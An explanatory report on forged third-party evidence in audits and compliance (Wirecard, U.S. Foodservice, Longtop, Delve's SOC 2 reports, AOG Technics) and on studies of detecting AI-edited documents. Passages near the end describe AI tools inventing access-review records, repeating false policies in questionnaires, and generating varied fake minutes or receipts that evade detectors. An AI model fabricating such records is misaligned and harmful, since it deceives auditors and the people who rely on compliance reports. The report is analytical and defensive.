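EY came closest to the truth in 2016, through its own Indian firm. In the early summer, an EY partner in India passed on what he had heard from the finance chief of Hermes, an Indian business Wirecard had recently bought. According to the partner, senior Wirecard managers might secretly own part of the fund that had sold Hermes. The seller would receive another €110 million if Hermes met its targets, and Wirecard's head of accounting had allegedly told staff to invent sales to meet them. The finance chief had also asked the EY partner what evidence he needed to accept the revenue, and what "personal compensation" he would expect. A second EY partner backed up the account.

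In response, EY's forensic specialists began an investigation called Project Ring in September 2016, with Wirecard's management board as the client. Wirecard's finance chief offered to disclose his personal assets but withdrew the offer four days later. For months afterwards, Wirecard failed to assemble reliable transaction data. On 16 March 2017 EY told the finance chief that revenue recorded in 2015 and 2016 lacked adequate proof. On 29 March it warned the supervisory board that unless it quickly received evidence on more than 20 open questions, it would qualify its opinion, publicly stating reservations about the accounts.

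A week later EY signed without reservations. According to Rödl & Partner, two days before the signing date EY had received mostly statements from the management board in answer to the open questions. By then the forensic team had found signs that someone was deliberately inflating Hermes's earnings, but it had not yet done the interviews and email reviews needed for the other three allegations. The audit team recorded arguments for discounting the earnings finding. To address the suspicion that managers had a stake in the seller, EY asked senior staff to sign a written declaration. The head of accounting, whom the whistleblower had accused, was among those who signed.

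The Indian allegations did not mention Citadelle, so pursuing them would not necessarily have uncovered the false letters. But the allegations included invented revenue, management involvement and an apparent attempt to bribe an auditor. Any one of these was a good reason to stop relying on confirmations from parties that management had chosen.

EY has said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, BNN Bloomberg reported. But Germany's audit regulator, Apas, found "grave" and "repeated" breaches of professional duty in EY's Wirecard work, according to PYMNTS. EY said it disagreed with the findings but did not challenge the decision in court. Collusion helps explain why the letters looked sound, but not why EY accepted the board's word on questions about the board.

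### KPMG's investigation and the banks in Manila

In October 2019, after the Financial Times published evidence that partner business might be fictitious, Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) states that after six months the firm had received no transaction data from the partners for 2016 to 2018, no contracts between partners and merchants, and no account statements or bank confirmations for the escrow accounts in those years. NZ Herald quotes KPMG's finding that nobody had provided bank statements to prove that the first trustee had received about €1 billion. The newspaper also reports that KPMG lacked original documents and could not conclusively judge how reliable the confirmations sent to EY were.

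Near the end of the investigation, Wirecard gave KPMG partner transaction data from its own platform for December 2019. KPMG warned that one month of data could not support conclusions about earlier years or the rest of 2019. According to press reports, Bellenhaus later testified in the Munich court that he and others had fabricated records for KPMG, including transaction data. If so, the conspirators found it easier to invent a month of data than to produce a bank's original records for three years.

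By this time, Wirecard said the money had moved to two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, where a new trustee, a lawyer in Manila, held €1.9 billion. According to press accounts, auditors visited branches of both banks in March 2020 and employees there vouched for the accounts. EY then asked for the trustee to send €440 million to a Wirecard account in Germany in four equal payments, which would be harder to fake, but the money never arrived.

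In mid-June the banks told EY that the documents were fake and that Wirecard was not a client. On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for the €1.9 billion, and four days later its board said the money probably did not exist, according to BTW Media. The Philippine central bank said none of the money had entered the country's financial system. BDO blamed an employee for a false certificate, and the Bank of the Philippine Islands suspended a junior manager whose signature appeared on one of the documents. These are the banks' own accounts, and they don't explain why the employees would have helped.

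### What the courts have decided so far

The Singapore judgment is the clearest criminal finding that the trustee's letters were false. Both men said they would appeal, and in March 2026 a judge deemed O'Sullivan a flight risk and revoked his bail while his appeal was pending, as reported in The Star's *Briton sentenced to jail in January by Singapore court over Wirecard-linked offences* (2026). In 2022 a civil court in Munich declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void.

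The criminal trial of former chief executive Markus Braun, Bellenhaus and the former head of accounting began in Munich in December 2022. After more than 300 days of hearings, the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026). Marsalek fled in 2020 and has not stood trial.

Braun denies the charges and says that the partner business was real and that Marsalek and others stole the profits without his knowledge. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports that on 14 September 2026 the presiding judge called this theory speculation and said the court had found no sign that the partner business existed. The remark indicates how the judges see the evidence, but it is not a judgment. DW's *Wirecard* reports that Bellenhaus has confirmed the main points of the charges and that Braun's lawyers call Bellenhaus the main perpetrator. A witness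 who may receive a lighter sentence for cooperating has a reason to want the court to believe him, so documents that support his story are important.

Even if Braun were right in the Munich dispute and the partners had earned real money, Citadelle's letters would still be false because it did not hold the balances it confirmed.

### U.S. Foodservice: suppliers who signed

Wirecard's early letters depended on one small firm. At U.S. Foodservice, a Maryland food distributor owned by the Dutch group Ahold, dozens of suppliers could have contradicted the company, but some of their staff signed false confirmations.

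Suppliers pay food distributors promotional allowances, which are rebates for buying and promoting their products. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, executives at the distributor U.S. Foodservice overstated these rebates by at least $700 million. The company's auditor, Deloitte, wrote to suppliers to confirm how much they had paid and still owed. The executives persuaded or pressed people at the suppliers to sign confirmations of the inflated figures. Some suppliers received side letters assuring them that they did not owe the money.

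In January 2005 the SEC sued nine people who worked for or represented suppliers, alleging that they knew the figures they had signed were materially wrong. Several settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Many worked in sales, which helps to explain why they might sign, since a salesperson has a lot to lose by refusing a favour to their largest customer. With a side letter in hand, they may also have thought that signing would cost the supplier nothing.

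Sending more letters protected Deloitte less than one might expect, because the same customer could pressure every supplier. But the scheme needed many accomplices, and any of them could end it. During the audit of the 2002 accounts, a supplier told Deloitte that it had signed a false confirmation. Ahold announced in February 2003 that it would have to restate its earnings. Investors later sued Deloitte, but in 2009 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because they had not argued strongly enough that Deloitte knew of the fraud or recklessly ignored it.

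### Longtop: confirmations the banks disowned

Longtop Financial Technologies sold software to Chinese banks and was listed in New York. In spring 2011 short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, questioned its unusually high margins. Longtop could cite large cash balances that Deloitte's Chinese firm had confirmed with the company's banks.

Deloitte resigned on 22 May 2011 in a letter that Longtop published. Deloitte wrote that when its staff went back to the banks, bank employees told them that earlier confirmations were false. The banks had no record of some transactions, reported different balances, and listed large loans that the earlier replies had omitted. Deloitte began a second round of confirmations on 17 May, but Longtop officials stopped it within hours. According to the letter, they told banks that Deloitte was not the company's auditor, seized confirmation papers on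 bank premises, and threatened to keep Deloitte's staff in Longtop's offices unless they left their files behind. Three days later, Deloitte wrote, Longtop's chairman admitted by phone that there was fake cash on the books because there had been fake revenue.

The letter attributes the interference to Longtop's people and does not identify who produced the earlier false replies. Commentators at the time inferred that employees at local branches had helped, because Deloitte had previously confirmed the balances with the banks. That is plausible, but Longtop could also have intercepted the confirmations, and no trial has settled the question. Press accounts say the decisive visits were an attempt to bypass the branches and go to the banks' head offices.

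### Why outsiders lie, and who can contradict them

The helpers differed in what they stood to gain and in how much of the truth they controlled.

| Third party | Likely motive | Safeguard that fails | What can expose the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee or adviser | Keeping a client that brings in fees | A direct request to the named holder of the money | The bank where the money is supposed to be, or a demand for payment |
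| Supplier's salesperson | Keeping a large customer | Letters to many separate companies | The supplier's finance department, later cash receipts, or a confession |
| Junior bank employee | A bribe or pressure from a client, though rarely proven | A bank's letter or a visit to a branch | Head-office staff who check the bank's central records |

In each case, the useful second source is someone who can see the same facts and gains nothing from the lie. Such a source is harder to find when the third party is itself an audit firm, as in the allegations about reports prepared through the compliance company Delve.

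A request to head office works only if someone there checks the central records. If head office forwards the letter to the branch that manages the account, the letter may reach the colluder. The method also doesn't help if senior bankers are involved or the bank's own records are false.

A company can also pass a payment test dishonestly, by borrowing money for a few days or sending its own money around in a circle. The size of EY's request made this difficult, since few people can borrow €440 million without leaving a trail. A test payment of €1 million would have proved little about €1.9 billion. Even a successful transfer shows only that the money was available that day, so the auditor also has to find out where it came from and where it went next.

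### What an AI auditor could have found

An AI auditor that compared Citadelle's three letters from March 2016 with Wirecard's ledger would have found that the accounts and amounts matched. The letters would also have passed a check of the sender, letterhead and signature. Marsalek had supplied the wording, but his email to Citadelle was not in EY's files. Any similarity between the letters and Wirecard's own documents would have been weak evidence of his role, because auditors often give the confirming party a standard form to fill in.

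Software might have done better at finding out who Citadelle was. Singapore's public company register records directors and company secretaries, so a search for Citadelle and Senjo would probably have revealed a connection. An AI auditor could run this search on every confirming party, while a person may run it only when suspicious. The connection would have been a reason to write to the bank, though not proof that Citadelle was lying, since firms like it serve many companies honestly.

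The audit files contained other clues. According to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released*, Wambach's team pointed to Wirecard's unusually close links with its Asian partners and to high, rising margins in a business where it added less value than in its core operations. A language model given several years' papers together could have detected the repeated sentence about liability risks and compared it with the growing amount of security. But EY's auditors had recorded many of the oddities and then accepted management's explanations. A model asked to summarise the partner business could have reproduced those explanations clearly and accurately, making them look more settled than they were.

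EY's list of open questions from March 2017 is a better example of where software could have helped. As with Cantor's conflicting liens, a system could have kept each question open until outside evidence arrived. It could also have compared the names in the whistleblower's allegations with the signatures on the declaration and flagged the head of accounting. Neither step requires judging whether anyone is lying. An AI auditor also has no use for "personal compensation", but a person with authority to close its open questions may face the same deadline and temptation as before.

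At U.S. Foodservice, an AI auditor could have compared each confirmed rebate with the supplier's contract and purchase volumes, then checked whether the cash had arrived. It could also have flagged replies from salespeople and asked the supplier's finance department for a second confirmation. It would not have seen the side letters, because neither party had any reason to put them in the audit file.

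Longtop's earlier confirmations would have given an AI auditor less evidence of fraud, since they agreed with the books. Deloitte learned the truth by asking the banks again. If an AI auditor had read the banks' records directly, Longtop's staff would have had no confirmation papers to seize, but they could still have refused to authorise that access.

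## Fabricated compliance evidence and certificates

Wirecard's fraud was exposed soon after EY asked for a transfer of €440 million and the money never came. Compliance reviewers can rarely run a test like that. For example, when managers are supposed to check access rights every quarter, the proof that they did is usually a note they wrote themselves. Skipping the check leaves no money missing, and the company may not notice a problem until someone breaks in.

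Compliance evidence takes little skill to fabricate. Anyone can write minutes of a board meeting that never took place. A screenshot of a laptop's security settings shows one screen at one moment, and the employee can change the settings a minute later. A company can pass off a cheap automated scan for known flaws as a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. Forging a certificate is riskier because a doubtful reader can check with the issuer named on it.

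### What Delve sold

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other proofs of compliance. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build the company, which was later valued at $300 million. In March 2026, *Delve*, by the anonymous author DeepDelver (2026), accused the company of faking compliance for hundreds of customers. DeepDelver is a former Delve client, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve denies the allegations, and no court or regulator is known to have ruled on them.

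DeepDelver describes the product from a customer's perspective. The sales team promised SOC 2 compliance for about ten hours of work and cut the price from $15,000 to $6,000, including a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. The software then presented tasks with the answers already filled in, including board minutes, ten business risks and three simulated security incidents, and the customer could accept each one with a click. A ready-made policy stated that the company managed its laptops centrally, but in practice employees uploaded screenshots of their firewall settings. The customer could also publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any work. When the process ended, the page still listed a penetration test and data-recovery exercises that the company had never carried out.

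Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the minutes, policies and forms are templates, which other compliance platforms also provide, and that customers are responsible for reviewing and finishing them. This is a reasonable defence of a template policy, because a policy states what a company intends to do and becomes accurate if the company adopts and follows it. Minutes, however, record an event. A form with blank spaces for attendance and decisions is a template, but a finished account of a discussion is false unless the discussion happened, regardless of who was responsible for editing it.

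DeepDelver makes a more serious charge about employees who had missed the start of the period under review. Delve allegedly marked their training, background checks and device security as complete although they had done nothing, using identical text for each person and without requiring a click from the customer. Delve has said in general terms that it does not fake evidence, but it does not discuss this charge in its point-by-point reply.

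The author, DeepDelver, has a motive to shift blame to Delve. DeepDelver says their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when false answers went to a prospective customer. Still, people seldom invent admissions that make them look this bad.

### The leaked reports

The charges about the audit reports are easier to test, because DeepDelver published the files. In December 2025 an anonymous email alerted Delve's customers to a public spreadsheet with links to their draft reports. Kaushik confirmed the leak a few days later but assured customers that it did not affect the validity of their reports, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. DeepDelver counted 575 files, including 494 SOC 2 reports.

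DeepDelver found the same sentence, about security software that scans devices automatically, in 493 of the 494 reports. An oddly worded sentence about "cloud architecture" also appeared in 493, and another sentence appeared in 492 with the same grammatical mistake. The best-known claim about the reports, as Corporate Compliance Insights puts it, is that 493 were nearly identical. That goes further than DeepDelver's count, because shared sentences don't show how similar whole documents are. DeepDelver does say that everything in each report came from a master template except a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and a staff chart.

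Delve replies that shared wording is expected, because most platforms let customers adopt a fixed set of controls based on published standards, and that its templates come from auditors. This is plausible for a list of controls, since two companies that both require two-factor login can describe the requirement in the same words. It is less convincing for the section that is supposed to describe each company's own systems, where DeepDelver found the repeated sentences. Still, the repetition proves only that Delve used a template, which Delve does not deny.

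Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type 2 reports, each covering about three months. All 259 stated that the accountant could not test the response to security incidents because no one had reported any. An accountant may properly write this if nothing happened that would have triggered the control. But all 259 also recorded no significant changes in staff roles and no customer departures, which is hard to believe of so many young companies.

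One control in the reports is that the company maintains insurance against cyber incidents. The accountant could test this by reading the insurance policy, but the stated result is that testing was impossible because there had been no cyber incidents. According to DeepDelver, all 259 reports contain this mismatch. An AI auditor that compared each control with its result could flag it without seeing any other company's report.

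However, the leaked files were drafts, which alone cannot show whether accountants later tested the controls and replaced the standard text. If they did, the identical results were placeholders that never reached a reader.

### Who wrote the auditors' conclusions

A SOC 2 report is valuable because an independent accountant writes part of it. The company describes its systems and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The accountant decides how to test the controls, records the results and gives an opinion.

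DeepDelver says that some of the leaked drafts lacked the customer's signature, company description and network diagram, yet already contained the auditor's opinion, the tests and their results. The drafts also carried the licence number of the audit firm Accorp. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises a related charge that conclusions existed before the review period had ended. If that is true of any final report, its conclusions did not come from testing over the full period.

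Delve says that it gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft report for customers to edit, and that licensed auditors then independently test the controls and issue the final report. By this account, the draft exists before the testing, which is consistent with what DeepDelver found. But it does not explain why a draft written before the tests would contain their results. One innocent explanation is that the draft used an auditor's template with default text.

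DeepDelver says that over six months more than 99 per cent of Delve's customers used one of two audit firms, Accorp or Gradient, which it calls Indian "certification mills" operating through American shell companies. Delve says that the firms in its network are independent and accredited, that other platforms use them too, and that customers may choose their own auditor. If the firms signed Delve's text without testing anything, the arrangement resembled the one at Wirecard, where Jan Marsalek drafted the trustee's letter and the trustee put it on his letterhead. The firms' working papers would show whether they did any testing, since they should record which employees or accounts an accountant selected, on what date, and what the accountant found.

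### What investors, the profession and the courts have done

Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, said the accelerator had asked Delve to leave over a breakdown of trust. The Tech reported that Kocalar described the departure as "parting ways". An accelerator can drop a company for many reasons, so the decision is weak evidence about the reports themselves.

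Delve's tone changed within weeks. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and penetration tests, and halting any automation that touched the audit process. It would also put customers in direct contact with their auditors and make clear that templates were only starting points. These measures closely match the charges, though a company under this much pressure might take them even if the charges were false.

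In the same statement, Kaushik blames a cyberattack, saying that an attacker bought Delve's product under false pretences, copied internal data and used it for a smear campaign. In December, he had told customers that human error had made the document public. Both accounts could be true if someone found an exposed file and copied it. How DeepDelver's group got the drafts matters for the law on data theft, but it doesn't change what the drafts contain. Delve's complaint that someone took its audit-tracking spreadsheet suggests that the spreadsheet is genuine.

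The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has posted a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promises action against any members who broke professional standards, lacked a licence or had not enrolled in peer review. It can also refer unlicensed firms to the state boards that regulate accountants.

In peer review, accountants from outside a firm inspect a sample of its work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the AICPA's May 2026 instructions to these reviewers. Reviewers should ask how a firm uses compliance platforms and whether it finishes engagements implausibly fast. If the answers worry them, they may select several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's. Engagements with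 identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. From 1 June, AICPA staff were also to contact the leaders of these reviews directly. The guidance does not mention Delve, but it addresses the same weakness, which is that a copied report can look adequate when read alone.

The comparison comes too late for some customers. A new firm's first peer review is normally due 18 months after it enrols, so until then "enrolled" means only that the firm has joined the programme. Pearlman points out in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that the people behind a poor firm could start another one and get a fresh 18 months. Pearlman's employer sells tools for checking suppliers, but the timing rule comes from the AICPA.

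Delve is also a defendant in *White and Beltran v. Mercor.io*, a US federal case that ComplianceHub.wiki lists among five lawsuits over a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting start-up. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a software tool. Berrie AI, which makes LiteLLM, is the third defendant. The breach does not show that anyone's compliance report was false, because companies with properly tested controls suffer breaches too. But a lawsuit can force the parties to produce documents, and the most important ones here are the audit firms' working papers.

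### AOG Technics: certificates the manufacturer disowned

AOG Technics, a British broker of aircraft parts, forged documents. After an investigation by the UK's Serious Fraud Office, its director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, pleaded guilty in December 2025 to fraudulent trading between 2019 and 2023.

Airlines and repair shops rely on a part's release certificate to know that they may fit it to an engine. The approved manufacturer or repair organisation that issues the certificate certifies that the part meets the approved design and is in a condition to fly. AOG was a broker that sold parts for the CFM56, an engine used on many Airbus A320s and Boeing 737s and made by CFM International (a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran). AOG was supposed to pass on certificates from approved organisations, but it forged them.

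According to press accounts, the fraud came to light in June 2023, when engineers at the maintenance arm of TAP Air Portugal noticed that a damper, a small part that reduces vibration, looked worn although its papers described it as new. They checked with Safran, the supposed issuer, which said the papers were forged. Europe's aviation safety agency warned the industry in August. It said that in each confirmed case, the organisation named on the certificate had denied issuing it or supplying the part.

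CFM and its owners sued AOG in London the following month and told the court that AOG had sold thousands of parts with false papers. By October CFM had traced suspect parts to more than 100 engines, and airlines had to take aircraft out of service to replace the parts.

Any buyer could have made the same enquiry during the previous four years. But the certificate exists so that buyers don't have to enquire about every bolt and seal, and the forms looked right. TAP's engineers asked because they could see that the part in their hands did not match its description. A compliance reviewer who reads a false note about an access review has no physical object to compare it with.

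Asking the issuer would also achieve less in the Delve case. A customer who doubted a SOC 2 report could send it to the accounting firm that had supposedly signed it. The firm would disown a report that a stranger had forged, as Safran disowned the certificates. But if the firm had signed without testing, as DeepDelver alleges, it would truthfully confirm that the report was its own. The customer would have to ask a harder question, such as which employees' access the firm had tested and when.

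### Why compliance evidence gets so little scrutiny

Reviewers often have to rely on a description of a control instead of examining the control itself. *SOC Reports* (2026), from the accounting firm AAFCPAs, warns against treating policies and dashboards as substitutes for what an organisation actually does. A policy can be complete and well written even if nobody follows it. Even a reviewer who examines the system itself depends on the people who run it. In December 2025, US prosecutors indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former manager at a government contractor, according to the law firm WSGR. They allege that she falsely claimed the contractor's cloud service had the required security controls and obstructed an audit by concealing the deficiencies.

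The company under review also chooses and pays the reviewer. The same is true of financial audits, but in the SOC 2 market a software vendor may act as an intermediary. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists arrangements that can threaten an accountant's independence. A vendor may refer most of an accounting firm's clients, sell the examination as part of a package and set the fee, or impose a deadline regardless of how much testing the accountant thinks is necessary. An accountant who gives one customer an unfavourable report may lose all of the vendor's future referrals, which are worth far more than the fee for that examination. A month before DeepDelver's post, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility* warned about unrealistic deadlines and platforms that promise favourable outcomes.

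Few of the people who ask for a SOC 2 report seem to study it. DeepDelver says that quite a few large customers never opened the author's report and simply ticked a box. The person requesting it often wants to start using the supplier's product, and reading the report closely can only delay that. Stricter customers asked for the penetration test report and the latest risk assessment, and the author's company lost several deals because it could not answer honestly. These buyers exposed the gap between the paperwork and the company's actual practices with ordinary follow-up questions that required no forensic skill.

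Not asking can harm people who never see the report. Some of Delve's customers process Americans' health records, which federal law protects. If their reports were false, these customers may wrongly believe they comply with that law, as The Tech points out, and the patients have no way to check.

### AI as author and reviewer

Delve marketed its product as AI, but DeepDelver says it contained hardly any. The alleged fabrications came from fixed templates, and their repeated wording exposed them. A language model could avoid this repetition by writing hundreds of sets of minutes with different attendees, agendas and phrasing, each suited to the company's size and trade. Peer reviewers who compared five such reports would find no recycled sentences, though they might still notice identical sample sizes or tests.

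Suppose an AI auditor checks whether a company meets a requirement to review access rights every quarter. Using the requirement and the staff list, a drafting system has produced a record dated 30 June, which states that the head of engineering reviewed 42 accounts and removed two. The auditor looks for a date, a responsible person, the accounts covered and the outcome. It finds all four because the drafting system wrote the record to satisfy the same requirement. The record passes, but the pass is no evidence that anybody reviewed an account.

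Compliance evidence can be fabricated without anyone intending to deceive. If a user tells a model to complete every field but gives it no record of a review, the model may invent a record, and a busy manager may approve it. Drafting with AI is harmless when the system works from real data, such as when it summarizes a log of removed accounts. An AI auditor may be unable to tell from the text alone whether a document summarizes real data or was invented.

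The login system's log can distinguish a genuine review from a fabricated one. If the head of engineering removed two accounts on 30 June, the log should show two removals that day, and an AI auditor with direct access could check this in seconds for every quarter and every customer. A dishonest company could create two dummy accounts and delete them on the right date, but this would take a fair share of the work that an honest review requires.

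DeepDelver's account contains a small example of AI passing on a false record. When a prospective customer sent a security questionnaire, Delve's AI answered about 70 per cent of the questions. DeepDelver says tens of those answers were false because the tool relied on policies that falsely described central laptop management and a 200-hour penetration test. Kaushik cites the same 70 per cent as evidence that the AI works. Both claims can be true, because a tool can accurately repeat what a policy says even when the policy is false.

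Delve's AI assistant seems to have been better at spotting weak evidence. DeepDelver says it told the author more than half the time that the evidence in the platform was insufficient. The author could still accept the pre-filled forms, and did so after Delve's staff said that no customer had ever failed an audit.

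## Can people or software recognise a forged document?

Experiments give a better measure of how often inspection works than known fraud cases, which leave out most of the forgeries that reviewers catch early. Researchers know which documents in an experiment are forged, so they can count how many a reviewer finds. In the experiments below, the reviewer sees only the documents and cannot call the bank to check them.

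### Three kinds of clue

Visual traces are flaws in the image of the page. The digits of an altered amount may be slightly too bold, or the paper behind them may be too smooth. Some traces are too faint for people to see. For example, a camera or scanner leaves fine noise across the whole image, and software can detect a patch where the noise differs.

File structure and metadata are everything in a file besides the visible page, including its fonts and any traces of revision. If a bank produces all its statements with the same software, an extra font in one of them is a reason to question it. These clues disappear when someone prints and rescans the document, as prosecutors allege happened with Cantor's title policies.

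Contradictions in content are statements that cannot all be true. The items on a receipt may not add up to the total, or a payslip may show a salary that never reaches the employee's bank account. Finding them takes time and the right documents to compare, but no forensic skill.

An AI auditor that receives only a document's extracted text can look for contradictions in it, but most of the other clues to forgery are missing.

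### Three loan reviewers and 134 altered files

An experiment from October 2026 came close to real working conditions, though it was very small. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors. The researchers started with 47 genuine bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar records, all belonging to one consenting person. AI agents used a PDF editing tool to replace that person's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious loan applicants, leaving every amount, date and balance unchanged.

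This produced 134 forged PDFs. Each reviewer got one applicant's package of 42 to 47 files, with instructions to carry out an ordinary loan review and note any problems, including doubts about authenticity. Nobody told the reviewers that the files were forged.

The reviewers returned 132 judgements and marked 115 of the files as clear. The researchers checked every stated concern against the genuine originals. In 14 judgements (10.6 per cent), the reviewer had noticed something caused by an edit. All 14 involved a mismatched identifier, such as an account number that differed between a statement's summary and its detailed pages.

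No reviewer identified an edit by how it looked. On seven savings statements, reviewers wrote that transactions looked cropped or edited, or that the background was inconsistent, but the genuine statements have the same shaded bands. Those seven judgements count among the 14 only because the reviewer had also noticed an account number that didn't match. Reviewers suspected three other files because of a large transfer, zero balances and some very small amounts, all of which were in the original records.

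How often reviewers found a mismatch depended on where it was.

| Mismatched identifiers in the file | Judgements | Concern traceable to an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file itself | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
| Only between this file and another | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

A person can compare two pages of one statement in seconds, but a package of 47 files contains more than a thousand possible pairs. No reviewer reported that account numbers on the payslips differed from those on the bank statements. Software could compare every identifier in the package, but it would also flag honest applicants who have several accounts or have recently moved. The experiment did not measure how often that would happen.

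The mismatches were by-products of the editing, and the researchers knowingly left them in. This gave the reviewers more clues than a careful forger would have. Replacing each number consistently would have removed every clue that led to the 14 concerns. Reviewers might then have found something else, but nobody tested that.

The study used three reviewers and gave each a different package, so the 10.6 per cent could reflect these people or these files as much as the profession. It included no genuine packages, so it cannot show how often the same reviewers would have doubted an honest applicant. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 each for a job advertised as taking one to three hours, and the researchers did not record how long they spent. One reviewer later reported mislabelled results and changed 18 files from suspicious to clear. A package that passed this review might still not secure a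 loan, because a lender may contact the employer or the bank before paying out.

Some of the authors work for Scam AI, a company that builds software for detecting forged documents and deepfakes and has a commercial interest in showing that people miss forgeries. The company released the data for three of the studies described below: AIForge-Doc, its successor, and GPT4o-Receipt. These ties are a reason to check whether other groups find the same pattern.

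### Small edits to a photographed page

The older way to change a number in an image was to paste in digits copied from elsewhere. This can leave seams and repeated patterns, which forensic software finds fairly reliably. An AI image editor instead creates new pixels to match the surrounding font, paper and lighting. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *AIForge-Doc* that each edit costs about one US cent and takes less than a second.

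They used two such editors to change one field, usually a number, in each of 4,061 receipts and forms in nine languages. The altered field typically covered 0.9 per cent of the image. They then tested two forensic detectors, TruFor and DocTamper, and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. TruFor is a general detector that looks for breaks in the noise left by a camera. DocTamper specialises in documents and was trained on conventional edits.

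The researchers scored each detector by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen forgery a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine document. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0. TruFor scored 0.751, DocTamper 0.563 and GPT-4o 0.509.

*When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026), a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, repeated the exercise with OpenAI's newer image model, GPT-Image-2. According to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, people identified the fakes correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, no better than chance. GPT-Image-2 did little better when tested on its own forgeries, scoring 0.532. It classified them as genuine nearly 85 per cent of the time, and more detailed prompts made the results worse.

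| Detector | Conventional edits | AIForge-Doc | GPT-Image-2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.96 | 0.751 | 0.599 |
| DocTamper | 0.98 | 0.563 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 0.509 | not tested |
| GPT-Image-2 | not tested | not tested | 0.532 |

The scores for conventional edits come from different test images, so the size of the drop is approximate. Neither forensic detector had been trained on AI edits, and training on them should help. AIForge-Doc tried seven image editors and rejected five, several of which garbled the text or got the numbers wrong. This made the test harder than a random sample of AI forgeries would be, but a forger would also discard the bad ones.

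A detector that analyses only pixels can miss an error that a reader would notice at once. In one AIForge-Doc example, an edit changes "2019/2020" on a form to "2319/2920". The new digits blend in with the rest of the form, but the years are centuries in the future.

### Documents that AI generates or edits at scale

In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), a separate group based at Chinese universities and the technology company Baidu, first tested whether documents are harder for detectors than other pictures. They took 545 photographs of documents and 545 of ordinary scenes, then used the same AI models in the same way to make a synthetic version of each. Across six detectors, the average AUC was about 7 percentage points lower for the documents.

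One reason is that a document is mostly blank paper, which contains little evidence either way. The traces of AI generation cluster around the text. Many detectors examine only a square from the middle of an image, which may be nearly empty on a receipt or certificate. When the researchers had their own detector examine the area with the most text, its average accuracy rose by 9.6 percentage points.

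They then built a larger collection, AIGDoc, with 27,000 document images made by 13 AI generators and editors. Each test had equal numbers of genuine and synthetic images, so guessing would be right half the time. On documents that GPT-Image-2 generated from scratch, eight of nine existing detectors were right between 47 and 51.3 per cent of the time, and the ninth reached 74.2 per cent. The researchers' own detector, which they trained on document images, reached 83.9 per cent.

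Detection accuracy varied greatly with the tool that made the forgery. The same detector was 99.5 per cent accurate on edits by ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, but only about 60 per cent on documents from Google's Nano Banana 2. An auditor doesn't know which tool a forger has used, and the forger can choose one that the detector handles badly.

The hardest files were born-digital documents, which have never been on paper. The bank statements and invoices that auditors receive are often of this kind. On these files, the researchers' detector scored 65.6 per cent on edits by one tool and 50 per cent on edits by another. One existing detector was right only 17.5 per cent of the time, so it must have called most of the genuine documents fake and most of the fakes genuine. It had learned what photographs look like, and so misclassified clean digital pages.

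Some newer detectors do better on pictures in general. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77 per cent accuracy on a set of GPT-Image-2 images, so even a recent generator leaves traces that software can learn to detect. But that set was not limited to documents, and Fu and colleagues found that good results on ordinary pictures do not reliably carry over to documents.

### Receipts that don't add up

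Language models did much better in an experiment where they could check the sums. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPT4o-Receipt*, had OpenAI's models write 935 receipts for invented purchases as text and then draw them as images, and mixed these with 300 genuine receipts. The text was supposed to have correct arithmetic, but the image model draws digits as shapes without calculating, so many of the finished receipts had totals that did not match the items.

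Five AI models examined every image, with instructions to check the appearance, the arithmetic, and facts such as the shop's address. Thirty people rated the same images for visual realism only.

| Reviewer | AI-made receipts found | Genuine receipts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| People, judging appearance | 77.0% | 12.0% |
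| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |

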